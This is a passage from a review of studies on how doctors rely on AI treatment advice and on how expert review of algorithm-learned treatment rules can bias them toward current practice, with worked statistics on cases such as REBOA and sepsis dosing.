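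The experiments also had no group that saw the patients without labels, and none that saw labels from a human expert. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public, in which they did not say the classification came from an AI. The label itself may therefore matter more than its source.

A doctor who follows a treatment rule at work is in a similar position. If she gives tablets to nearly everyone over 70, she will see many of them recover and have very few patients on the drip to compare them with, so her experience will seem to support the rule whether or not it is right.

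### The same advice for a White man and a Black woman

Advice could also affect patients unequally if doctors follow it more for some patients than for others. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) tested this in the preprint *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*. They showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw a White man play the patient, and the other half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's urgency, risk and medication, and could use any reference source except a language model. Then they got advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers.

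| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Both groups gained about 18 points, so the gap between them hardly changed. Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias.

The AI advice did not reduce the gap either. Physicians did better with the Black woman, which was unexpected because an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call. Each physician saw only one patient, so the group with the Black woman may also have included stronger physicians by chance.

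The two groups made equal gains in accuracy, but physicians who saw the White man started with more wrong answers. The advice corrected about a third of the wrong answers in that group and nearly half among physicians who saw the Black woman. With 25 physicians in each group, this difference could easily be chance, but it shows that whether the groups improved equally depends on how improvement is measured.

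Goh and colleagues had checked that GPT-4's answers stayed similar in meaning whether or not the description mentioned the patient's race and sex. Their experiment therefore tested only whether physicians use the same advice differently for different patients. It did not test the separate problem of a system that gives worse advice about Black patients, where physicians who followed the advice equally for everyone would pass the bias on. The experiment also used a single patient case and had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice.

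### Good advice that doctors did not use

In the antidepressant experiment, ignoring correct advice lowered clinicians' scores more than following wrong advice did. Two in three recommendations were correct, so a clinician who followed all of them would have scored 0.667. The clinicians scored 0.356 with the advice, almost the same as without it.

Correct advice raised their score from 0.357 to only 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance, while wrong advice lowered it to 0.299. The gain was 0.027 and the loss 0.058, so advice that clinicians used in this way would have to be right about 68% of the time just to break even:

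> 0.058 / (0.027 + 0.058) = 0.68

Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that clinicians wouldn't form an opinion of one system during the experiment. This also meant that clinicians couldn't come to trust any system. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug in 34% of cases, while those who said they were extremely familiar with it chose it in 5% of cases.

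It is fair to call this under-reliance only if the five experts were right. The clinicians may have scored low partly because practising psychiatrists and academic experts prefer different drugs. The researchers recruited participants through social media over two days and paid them with a $20 gift card, so some may also have answered in a hurry.

The doctors in the simulated ward also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152. Some may have thought a safe dose was clearly worse than their own, but Festor and colleagues had explained before the experiment that disagreeing with a recommendation was not the same as needing to stop it.

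This matters more when dangerous advice is rare. Suppose that 1 in 20 recommendations is dangerous and doctors behave as they did in the simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 42 of the 50 dangerous ones and about 276 of the 950 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten of their objections would be to safe advice. A developer who wanted to learn from those objections would have to separate the ones about dangerous advice from the rest.

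### Ignore, negotiate, consider or rely

Treatment advice often has several parts, and a doctor may accept only some of them. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) trained a new version of the AI Clinician on data from 18,143 patients. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four of these patients, one without advice and three with it. For each patient, the clinicians chose whether to raise, lower or maintain the fluids and the vasopressors.

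One patient was a woman of 39 with diabetes and poor kidneys who had already had fluids. The AI recommended more fluid and more vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues describe four ways in which clinicians used such advice, shown here with invented responses to this patient:

| Behaviour | Definition | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The advice affects none of the clinician's decisions | She treats the woman exactly as she had planned |
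| Negotiate | The clinician weighs each part and follows, adjusts or delays it | She gives more fluid now and waits to see whether the woman needs more vasopressor |
| Consider | The clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation as a whole | She either raises both or sets the advice aside |
| Rely | The clinician accepts some part of the advice in every decision | She raises at least one on the AI's advice, and does the same with her other patients |

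An experiment that counts only whether doctors followed the advice can easily miss negotiation, in which doctors follow part of a recommendation or change its timing. Negotiation also makes the benefit of a treatment rule harder to predict, because developers estimate how patients would fare if doctors followed the whole recommendation. Those estimates don't apply to a patient who gets the fluid at once and the vasopressor four hours later.

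For two of the four patients, the AI recommended the same changes that most of the senior physicians in the study chose without advice, so not all agreement with the AI was reliance on it. Sivaraman and colleagues' recordings of the clinicians' reasoning help distinguish the two, but people can't always say what influenced them.

Clinicians who ignored the AI were not necessarily wrong. The researchers deliberately looked for cases in which the AI Clinician departed from usual practice, and they note that critics have questioned both its recommendations and the method used to evaluate it. No trial has shown that following it saves lives.

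### When the patient is real

The doctors' decisions in these experiments could not affect any patient. McIntosh and colleagues (2021) compared simulated and real decisions at a cancer centre in Toronto. They trained a program to plan radiotherapy for prostate cancer by working out how to aim the radiation at the tumour while sparing surrounding healthy tissue. Physicians then compared the program's plan with one a human had made for the same patient.

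A study reported by the University of Toronto (2021) covered 100 patients. Physicians considered 89% of the machine-made plans acceptable and chose them over the human ones in 72% of cases. The program also cut the time to prepare a treatment from 118 hours to 47.

The 72% figure is an average across two phases. In the simulated phase, which used past patients, physicians chose the machine-made plan in 83% of cases. When the plan was for a patient they were about to treat, this fell to 61%, according to Hospital Healthcare's summary of the study. The drop was statistically significant, and McIntosh and colleagues could not fully explain it.

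Distrust of machines is probably not the whole explanation. The review *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* says the clinician who evaluated the plans was blinded to which one came from the program. Physicians might still have recognised the style of a plan. They might also have looked more closely, or preferred the most familiar plan, when a real patient would receive the treatment.

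The machine-made plans were "quantitatively superior" according to the review, so the physicians who turned them down may have relied too little on the AI. But some may have had a good reason that the measurements didn't capture, such as protecting the bowel of a man who had already had bowel surgery.

The results also depend on which doctors review the plans. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, radiation oncologists found 90% to 95% of the machine-made plans acceptable. But two of the four oncologists almost never preferred them to the human plans, while the other two often did. A study with only one of these pairs would have reached a very different conclusion about whether oncologists prefer the machine-made plans.

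### What doctors say and what they do

Researchers often ask doctors whether an explanation was useful. The experiments on treatment give little reason to rely on the answers.

After choosing their doses, the 86 doctors in the 2023 sepsis experiment rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Nagendran and colleagues found that neither a doctor's rating nor her general attitude to AI predicted how closely she followed the explained advice. Doctors in the simulated ward were much more positive, with an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But those who rated a particular explanation highly had looked at it no more often than those who rated it poorly.

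In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful but followed them less. Clinicians overall rated correct recommendations 3.52 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.40, so the ratings alone would hardly have revealed that a third of the advice was wrong.

Sivaraman and colleagues also found that clinicians valued explanations without agreeing with the AI more often. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed which characteristics had determined the patient's group than when it gave only a recommendation. Everyone saw the plain recommendation first, so some of the higher rating may have come from getting used to the program. With 24 clinicians, the study could also have missed a modest effect on decisions.

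Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, searched for studies that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust, and found ten. Explanations increased trust in five of the studies and had no effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the kind of explanation.

The five positive studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In one, researchers asked 295 physicians whether explanations would increase their trust, and those who found the results more understandable said they were more inclined to trust and use AI. Another surveyed ten physicians, and a third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged that all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. Most of the ten concerned medical images. The review's search ended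 in March 2023, before most research on doctors' use of language models.

The two studies with mixed results are the most relevant because they concern cancer prescribing. In the earlier one, Naiseh and colleagues (2021) interviewed physicians and pharmacists about five kinds of explanation. Some participants skipped the explanations because they were long, seemed redundant or delayed the decision. Others misunderstood them or showed confirmation bias, using them only to support what they had already decided.

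In the later study, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of chemotherapy advice on 41 practitioners. The participants found explanations easiest to understand when they gave examples of similar patients or showed what changes would alter the recommendation. They were more inclined to accept advice that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them recognise wrong advice. Some said they would be reluctant to use the tool because understanding it took so much effort.

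For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a program that helps match new patients with one of four treatments. The psychologists trusted the program more when its explanations listed points for and against a prediction, as they would themselves, and when it showed how uncertain its predictions were. They were willing to rely on it only for low-risk tasks such as screening patients before an interview.

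An honest display of uncertainty is a good reason for trust, and a stronger one than resemblance to the clinician's own reasoning, because a wrong recommendation can also resemble that reasoning. Kelly and colleagues studied how trust forms and did not test whether the psychologists would notice a wrong prediction.

### What pushes doctors towards each error

Doctors seem most likely to follow bad advice when they have little knowledge to check it against. The physicians who treated Lyndsay syndrome had none, and they kept believing a false label through 60 patients. The psychiatrists had firm habits and mostly kept to them, even when the advice was better. Doctors could react to a new treatment rule in either way, depending on whether it covers a rare disease or one they treat every week.

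Whether doctors reject advice also depends on how wrong it looks. Doctors in the simulated ward stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations, but this doesn't show how many would stop the drip rule, which recommends nothing unusual.

Experience may protect doctors from unsafe AI advice less than one would expect. In the 2023 sepsis experiment, years of experience had almost no relation to how closely doctors followed the AI. In the simulated ward, junior doctors stopped unsafe advice about as often as senior doctors, but juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. A hospital where juniors can't easily reach a senior colleague at night would lose the protection of those second opinions.

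The prostate study suggests that doctors become more selective when a real patient is involved. If so, experiments with vignettes overestimate how readily doctors accept advice, good or bad. Over-reliance would then be less of a worry, but a panel's approval of a treatment rule on paper would be a poor guide to whether the same doctors would use it. However, the evidence comes from one program at one cancer centre, and time pressure could make doctors less selective. Doctors in the simulated ward were not hurried and had about seven minutes per patient.

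Several other findings depend on a single small study. Only 19 doctors wore the eye-tracking glasses, the four ways of using advice come from 24 clinicians in one hospital system, and the unchanged gap between the White man and the Black woman comes from one patient case.

There is broader evidence that explanations don't make doctors better at judging treatment advice. Jacobs and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations when clinicians chose antidepressants, and Naiseh and colleagues found none for chemotherapy decisions. The eye-tracking results are consistent with this, although they are weak evidence on their own. But most of the explanations in these experiments were lists of patient features, similar cases or predicted risks. Only the antidepressant experiment included medical reasons for choosing a drug, and clinicians who got wrong advice did slightly better with those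 reasons than without them. Paragraphs written by a language model might persuade doctors more than a list would, or give them more to check, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

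## How reviewers' objections change the rule

When a doctor objects to a treatment rule, its developers can change the data or the list of patient characteristics and fit the tree again. They then show her the new tree and repeat the process until she is satisfied.

Suppose a doctor objects to the drip rule, which gives tablets to patients over 70, saying that the sickest old people got the drip. The developers add each patient's oxygen level on arrival and refit the tree. If she is right, the split on age disappears, and the developers have removed a real error.

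The second doctor says that old people need a drip. The developers remove age from the list of variables and refit, and the new tree splits on kidney function, which partly stands in for age. She objects to that too, so they adjust the data again until the tree assigns old people to the drip. The rule now matches her view, but there is no evidence in the records that it improved.

### A balloon in the aorta

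In *Can Artificial Intelligence Improve the Appropriate Use and Decrease the Misuse of REBOA?*, Bokenkamp, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe such a loop for REBOA, a balloon that doctors inflate inside the aorta, the body's main artery. They studied 100,615 American patients in shock from bleeding after a blunt injury, of whom only 803 had the balloon. They aimed to reduce deaths within 24 hours, and used the method behind the spleen rule to build a tree for choosing who should get the balloon.

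They then checked the best-performing tree for "clinical integrity and logic". If they found an inconsistency, they adjusted the dataset and repeated the steps until they had a final tree. According to a figure caption, physician feedback helped to select it.

Their one example of an inconsistency is the amount of blood a patient will receive, which is in the records but which nobody would know when the balloon goes in. The transfusion question in the spleen rule has the same problem. Objecting to such a variable is plainly sound, and a doctor can do it without any opinion on whether the balloon works. The same is true of objections to a misrecorded unit or an impossible blood pressure, so corrections of this kind don't push a rule towards current practice.

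The check missed some variables that, as Bokenkamp and colleagues acknowledge, were collected up to four hours after admission. The definition of shock has the same problem, because patients with a systolic pressure above 90 counted as in shock only if they received at least four units of red cells in the first four hours. A surgeon therefore can't know when these patients arrive whether the rule applies to them.

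One branch also sorts patients who have no pulse by whether their systolic pressure is at least 68. A patient without a pulse usually has no measurable pressure, so software may have filled in some of these values, or they may come from a different moment. The leaf with the largest estimated benefit is on this branch.

Bokenkamp and colleagues don't report how many rounds of feedback they went through, who gave it, what else the reviewers objected to, or how the rejected trees performed. So readers can't tell whether the reviewers removed a few impossible variables or a series of recommendations they disliked.

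Some strange splits remained in the final tree, which uses body mass index and pulse oximetry. Bokenkamp and colleagues call these variables seemingly irrelevant and suggest that the splits may be artefacts of the database or may have a significance that surgeons have yet to discover. They also note that the tree "aligns with the general indications" for the balloon. As with the heart valve tree, this agreement is weak evidence for the tree if reviewers sent back trees that did not align. The spleen rule, which comes from an overlapping team and the same database, contradicts the guidelines. Panossian and colleagues report no comparable check, but two papers are too few to show that the check explains the difference.

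### Which experts, and what they would miss

Whether a rule for using REBOA looks logical depends on who reviews it. *The end of balloons?*, a commentary by researchers who have worked on REBOA for years, says that the field has "believers and non-believers". In a European consensus, *ESTES recommendations for the treatment of polytrauma*, panel members disagreed strongly about a statement that doctors can use the balloon to control bleeding temporarily. A panel of believers might approve a decision tree that non-believers would send back.

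A randomised trial is better evidence than either group's opinion. In *Emergency Department Resuscitative Endovascular Balloon Occlusion of the Aorta*, Jansen, Hudson and colleagues enrolled 90 patients at 16 British trauma centres. Within 90 days, 54% of those assigned to standard care plus REBOA died, compared with 42% of those assigned to standard care alone. The researchers estimated an 86.9% probability that adding REBOA to standard care raised the odds of death. The trial was small, and only 19 of the 46 patients in the REBOA group had the balloon inflated. The results were published in 2023, but the paper on the tree does not cite them.

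The trial matters for how to read the tree's estimates. Bokenkamp and colleagues suggest that doctors have overused the balloon, because estimated mortality among the patients who had it would fall by 18 percentage points under the tree. Among those who did not have it, mortality would fall by 0.8 points, which they describe as minimal. But the second group is far larger:

> balloon withheld: 803 × 0.18 = about 145 deaths avoided
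>
> balloon added: 99,812 × 0.008 = about 800 deaths avoided

Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from using the balloon on more people, and the trial gives reason to doubt that this helps. The tree could still be right, because it recommends the balloon mainly for patients closer to death than most of those in the trial. But reviewers checking for clinical logic would be unlikely to question these recommendations, because the balloon's supporters already give it to patients with very low blood pressure.

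### Keeping three rules out of ten

Reviewers can steer a rule this way without worsening its estimated result, because the same records often support many different rules about equally well. Computer scientists call a group of rules like this a Rashomon set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds almost all the near-optimal small decision trees for a dataset, using far less time and memory than earlier methods.

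*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) treats this abundance as an opportunity. An expert can browse the trees and choose one that fits her knowledge, including knowledge she didn't think to state in advance. This helps because a doctor may not remember that pregnancy matters until she sees a tree that leaves it out.

It also lets her choose what she already believes. Suppose that developers find ten rules with the same estimated benefit. Four fit current practice and six are new. A panel keeps the three it finds most plausible, all from the familiar four. Call a rule sound if it would really help patients. What the panel has achieved depends on how often familiar rules are sound:

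| | Half of each kind are sound | 3 of 4 familiar and 1 of 6 new are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rules expected if the panel chooses | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Sound rules expected if three are drawn at random | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Chance of keeping a sound new rule if the panel chooses | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of keeping a sound new rule if three are drawn at random | 71% | 30% |

In the first case, the panel chooses no better than chance and loses all three sound discoveries. In the second, medical knowledge is a good guide, and the panel nearly doubles the number of sound rules but loses the one discovery. Most doctors would accept that trade, but a hospital that only wants rules matching current practice has little need for an algorithm.

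A real panel would occasionally keep a new rule, so the zeros are too low. The figures would be higher if developers asked reviewers for a reason that someone could check, like the one the first doctor gave about the drip rule.

Developers can do the same thing to themselves. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) use the title's term to mean searching accurate models for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen beforehand. They note that people may do this unscrupulously or just because they lack time or experience. For each of 23 datasets, they took the most important characteristic in a standard model and looked for more accurate models in which it dropped out of the top three. They found none in the time allowed for about a third of the datasets, but for a similar share, almost every more accurate model had different top characteristics.

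These were prediction models, and the explanations were importance scores, but the finding probably carries over to treatment rules. How much a panel can change a rule depends on the data. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure of this freedom, based on the largest share of near-optimal models in which any one characteristic is important. If age is near the top in all of them, reviewers who object to age can't remove it without accepting a worse estimated result, but they can at least see that loss.

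### Why the second approval adds nothing

Suppose the developers pick one of the panel's three rules and ask the same doctors whether it is sound. They say yes. How much more confident should anyone be? By Bayes' theorem:

> odds that the rule is sound after approval = odds before × (chance of approval if sound ÷ chance of approval if unsound)

If an outside panel approves 80% of sound rules and 40% of unsound ones, its approval doubles the odds that a rule is sound, raising a 50% chance to 67%. But the original panel will approve nearly any rule it has just picked for its plausibility, whether or not the rule is sound, so its approval barely changes the odds.

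The panel's first choice may well have been informative. In the right-hand column of the table, a rule the panel kept has a 75% chance of being sound, compared with 40% for a rule drawn at random. But counting that one opinion twice is a mistake, and using one panel to revise the rule and another to judge it avoids this.

A related kind of double counting happens when reviewers see results from the data before they comment. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, asked people which words in reviews of kitchen products would help to predict the star rating. Some people first saw the computer's estimate for each word, and their answers followed those estimates more closely than other people's did. Their answers therefore partly repeated information that was already in the training data.

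Daee and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how far each person moved from the computer's figure. If the computer says 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and the person answers 90% (9 to 1), her own contribution is 9/4, or 2.25. If she also answers 80%, her contribution is 1, which adds nothing. The average prediction error was 1.835 without human input, 1.744 with the answers taken at face value and 1.705 with the correction, which helped for all 22 participants. The participants' knowledge improved the predictions, but treating their agreement as new evidence lost some of the benefit. Doctors' agreement with a machine-generated tree may likewise add little new evidence.

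The loop can also make the test on held-out patients less independent. Daee and colleagues warn that if people revise a model after seeing its results on a validation set, that set becomes another training set. The REBOA team tested their trees on a separate half of the patients, but they list the check for logic after that test and say they repeated the steps, so they may have tested several trees on the same half.

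### When clinicians choose the inputs

Clinicians can also contribute before there is a tree to object to, and there is good evidence that this helps. *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations* (Ferstad, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used data from 281 patients with type 1 diabetes whose sensors measured their glucose every five minutes. Clinic staff had time to message only some patients each week. The algorithm had to learn whom to contact and what kind of message to send to keep glucose within the target range for more of the following week.

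In one version, software compressed two weeks of raw readings, 4,032 numbers per patient, into a few values and grouped past messages by similar wording. In another, the algorithm received summaries clinicians already use, such as average glucose, and message types with a medical meaning, such as advice about high readings. The learned policies beat random targeting only when both the patient data and the message types reflected clinical knowledge. The best policy would contact a quarter of the patients, and Ferstad and colleagues estimate that a message under it increases time in range by 6.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.6 to 7.6). They based this estimate on patients whose data they had not used to build or choose the policy.

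With so few patients, an algorithm has little chance of working out which patterns in 4,032 numbers matter, but clinicians had spent years doing that. Their summaries also existed before anyone knew which policy would result, so the clinicians could not have picked them to get a policy they liked.

Ferstad and colleagues did test for plausibility at the end. They want to recommend only policies that align with clinical best practice, since clinicians are unlikely to adopt others. Their best policy passes, partly because it prioritises patients whose glucose control has recently got worse. But patients who have just had a bad week tend to have a better one next, whether or not anyone writes to them. Ferstad and colleagues adjusted for this using what clinicians saw on their screens, and accept that some confounding may remain. If it does, it would push the policy towards the patients clinicians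 expect to see at the top of the list, so the plausibility test would not reveal it.

### Copying the majority

Matsson and colleagues build agreement with doctors into the method. They fit a decision tree that predicts which treatment doctors choose, then recommend the most common choice in each leaf. If three in four patients over 70 got the drip, the rule gives the drip to all of them. The basic version doesn't take into account how the patients fared.

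Such a rule is easier to evaluate than one that departs from current practice, because a handful of heavily weighted patients can dominate the estimate when few doctors did what a rule recommends. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

> effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 50 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, this is 100²/2,550, so the 51 patients are worth about four. Matsson and colleagues compared their rules with others from reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of treatments with the best estimated result:

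| Rule | Effective sample size, rheumatoid arthritis | Effective sample size, sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Most common treatment | 406 | 64 |
| Four reinforcement learning rules | 3 to 7 | 2 to 19 |
| Treatment chosen at random | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The last row shows how badly an evaluation can go wrong. Choosing sepsis doses at random scored 97.9 on a scale from −100 (everyone dies) to 100 (everyone survives). That would mean 99% survival, compared with 86% under the doctors' actual care.

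The most common treatment scored 74.1 for sepsis, or about 87% survival, too close to current practice to call an improvement. The difference was clearer for arthritis, where it lowered estimated disease activity by 1.8 points on a scale where 10 separates low from moderate disease. Following the majority could plausibly help by removing eccentric choices. But patients who get an unusual treatment may have unusual problems that the records don't show, which would make the majority's choice look better than it is.

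Matsson and colleagues accept that their rules may not be the best the data could yield, but argue that a rule nobody can evaluate has limited practical value. That is a fair reason to prefer their rules to reinforcement learning rules with an effective sample of three patients. It is a weaker reason if the majority is wrong, because the method turns a habit that affected three in four patients into a rule for all of them. The method also cannot discover a good treatment that few doctors use. In the leaf of the spleen tree where 21 of 273 patients had embolization, it could not recommend embolization, however well those 21 had done. Doctors would probably find its rules easy to approve, since the rules describe what most of their colleagues already do.

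## Ways to limit the bias that review introduces

A surgeon who plans a patient's treatment before reading the spleen rule is less likely to defer to the rule, but more likely to keep her own plan when the rule recommends a better one. Most ways to reduce bias in review involve a similar trade-off, and researchers have tested most of them only on diagnosis.

### Deciding before seeing the rule

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when clinicians see an AI's answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, while the other eight gave their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

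When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer before seeing the flag. The difference came mostly from minor findings and nearly disappeared for life-threatening ones. Deciding first took no extra time, as both groups spent about 190 seconds per X-ray.

But the radiologists who answered first then hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They ended up disagreeing with the AI on 11% of findings and were wrong on 10%, while the AI was wrong on 6%. Exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of them:

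> (11 + (10 − 6)) / 2 = 7.5 of the 11 percentage points

In a later trial, physicians also did worse on some measures when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did about 9% better. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference in final accuracy between the two orders.

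The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A reviewer's answer can similarly change a language model's explanation of a treatment rule, though not the finished rule itself, so developers should not show the model the reviewer's first answer.

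Confidence seems to make people less willing to give up a first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that when 27 people solving reasoning puzzles disagreed with an AI, their odds of adopting its answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. At that rate, someone who switches half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch a quarter of the time at 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are takes seconds and shows which objections may come mostly from reluctance to change their minds.

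Researchers can also get a baseline by withholding the AI's advice in some cases, which avoids asking physicians to commit to an answer before they see it. In a 2026 sepsis experiment, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*) did this for one randomly chosen patient per physician. This method shows how physicians as a group decide without advice, but not whether the advice changed a particular physician's mind.

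Having physicians decide first is probably worthwhile when they are reviewing a rule. If developers check each objection before acting on it, an unfounded objection means some extra time checking records, while a missed fault could harm patients. The trade-off may be different on a ward, where a doctor who ignores good advice gives a patient worse treatment.

### Combining independent judgements

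A doctor who doesn't see the AI's advice can't be swayed by it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands; if not, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, to calculate what would have happened if people's unaided decisions had been combined in this way. Four datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on lesions found during colonoscopy. The others covered tasks such as spotting deepfakes and predicting re-arrest.

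In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). Some datasets also included groups that saw explanations with the advice. In 16 comparisons with these groups, the procedure was more accurate in 11, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a task in which people working alone did barely better than chance.

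The reason for the gain lies in the cases where the first person and the AI disagree:

| | Right in the end if the person sees the advice | Right in the end if a second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

People who have already answered mostly keep their answer when they see advice. A second person has no answer to defend and so sides with a correct AI far more often, but also tends to repeat the AI's mistakes.

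Suppose that a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases and an AI in 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 56 cases, only the AI in 24 and only the doctor in 14:

> doctor sees the advice: 56 + 0.34 × 24 + 0.80 × 14 = about 75 right
>
> second doctor decides: 56 + 0.71 × 24 + 0.47 × 14 = about 80 right

If the AI were right in only 50 cases, the same percentages would mean correct decisions in 68 cases with advice and 62 with a second doctor. The procedure therefore helps only when the AI is usually right, as it was in 77% of the cases that Berger and colleagues studied. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

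A hospital could use this procedure for treatments, because it doesn't require known correct answers. But without them, nobody could tell whether decisions had improved, or whether the rule was right often enough for the procedure to help. Two surgeons who follow the same guideline would also outvote the spleen rule in most of the cases where it recommends something new. This would protect patients from the rule's mistakes, but they would also miss the benefit of any better treatment it identified.

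Developers can use surgeons' independent decisions to choose which parts of a treatment rule to investigate. They could ask surgeons to plan treatment for patients from every leaf, meaning each group that the rule gives the same recommendation, before any of the surgeons have seen the rule. If nearly all of them would operate on patients for whom the rule recommends embolization, that leaf needs investigating first.

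### Experts who score the options in advance

The 2026 sepsis experiment used expert ratings as a partial substitute for an answer key. Five experienced intensive care doctors, who saw no AI output, rated every possible treatment for six difficult patients on a scale from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). Sivaraman and colleagues then counted how often 228 other physicians chose a treatment with the highest score.

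| What the physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. When it was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the vasopressors. They also did better than physicians without advice, though that difference could be due to chance, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less directive formats to protect physicians' own reasoning, but those formats did not.

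The panel's scores are still opinions, but the panel could not defer to the AI or react against it, so its scores are a better standard than the opinions of doctors who have already read the advice.

### Planting faulty rules

Researchers can test whether reviewers notice faults by including some on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this in diagnosis, giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

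Developers could test a review panel by mixing faulty treatment rules with real ones. They also need to include some sound rules, because a panel that objects to everything will catch every fault. If a panel objects to 80% of faulty rules and 70% of sound ones, its objection multiplies the odds that a rule is faulty by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. If it objected to only 20% of the sound rules, its objection would multiply those odds by four.

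Planted faults can also give a rough idea of how many real ones a panel has missed. If the panel catches 6 of 8 planted faults and finds 3 real ones, the simplest estimate of the real total is 3 ÷ (6/8), or 4, suggesting that the panel missed one. The estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for a catch rate of 6 in 8 runs from 41% to 93%. It also assumes that real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, and confounding is usually harder to spot.

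Developers could deliberately introduce confounding by simulating records. They would take the characteristics of real patients, invent each patient's outcome under each treatment, and have the simulated doctors embolize mainly patients who look well. If the developers withheld information about how well patients looked from the algorithm, it would probably learn to favour embolization too strongly. They would know by how much because they had invented the outcomes.

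This takes work and honesty with the reviewers. Developers should warn them that some rules are faulty, which may make them warier than usual. Afterwards, developers should identify the faulty rules so that nobody uses them to treat a patient.

### Hiding the source

Two experiments on diagnosis suggest that labelling advice as coming from an AI or a human affects how physicians rate it more than whether they catch its mistakes. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice under either label. In a 2023 experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians rated its quality higher when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Hiding the source is therefore most useful when researchers ask physicians to rate advice.

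Hiding a rule's source from reviewers takes little effort but removes information they can use. A reviewer who knows that an algorithm learned the rule from records has a reason to ask who got which treatment and why. A cut-off as precise as 1.551 may also reveal the source, and rounding the number changes the rule. A sensible compromise is to ask for a verdict with the source hidden, then reveal the source and ask again.

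### Printing the evidence beside the rule

Stoumpou and colleagues published patient counts and deaths for every leaf of their heart valve decision tree. It is unknown whether such figures change a doctor's verdict on a rule, and the people who judged rules about films took little notice of how many films each rule covered.

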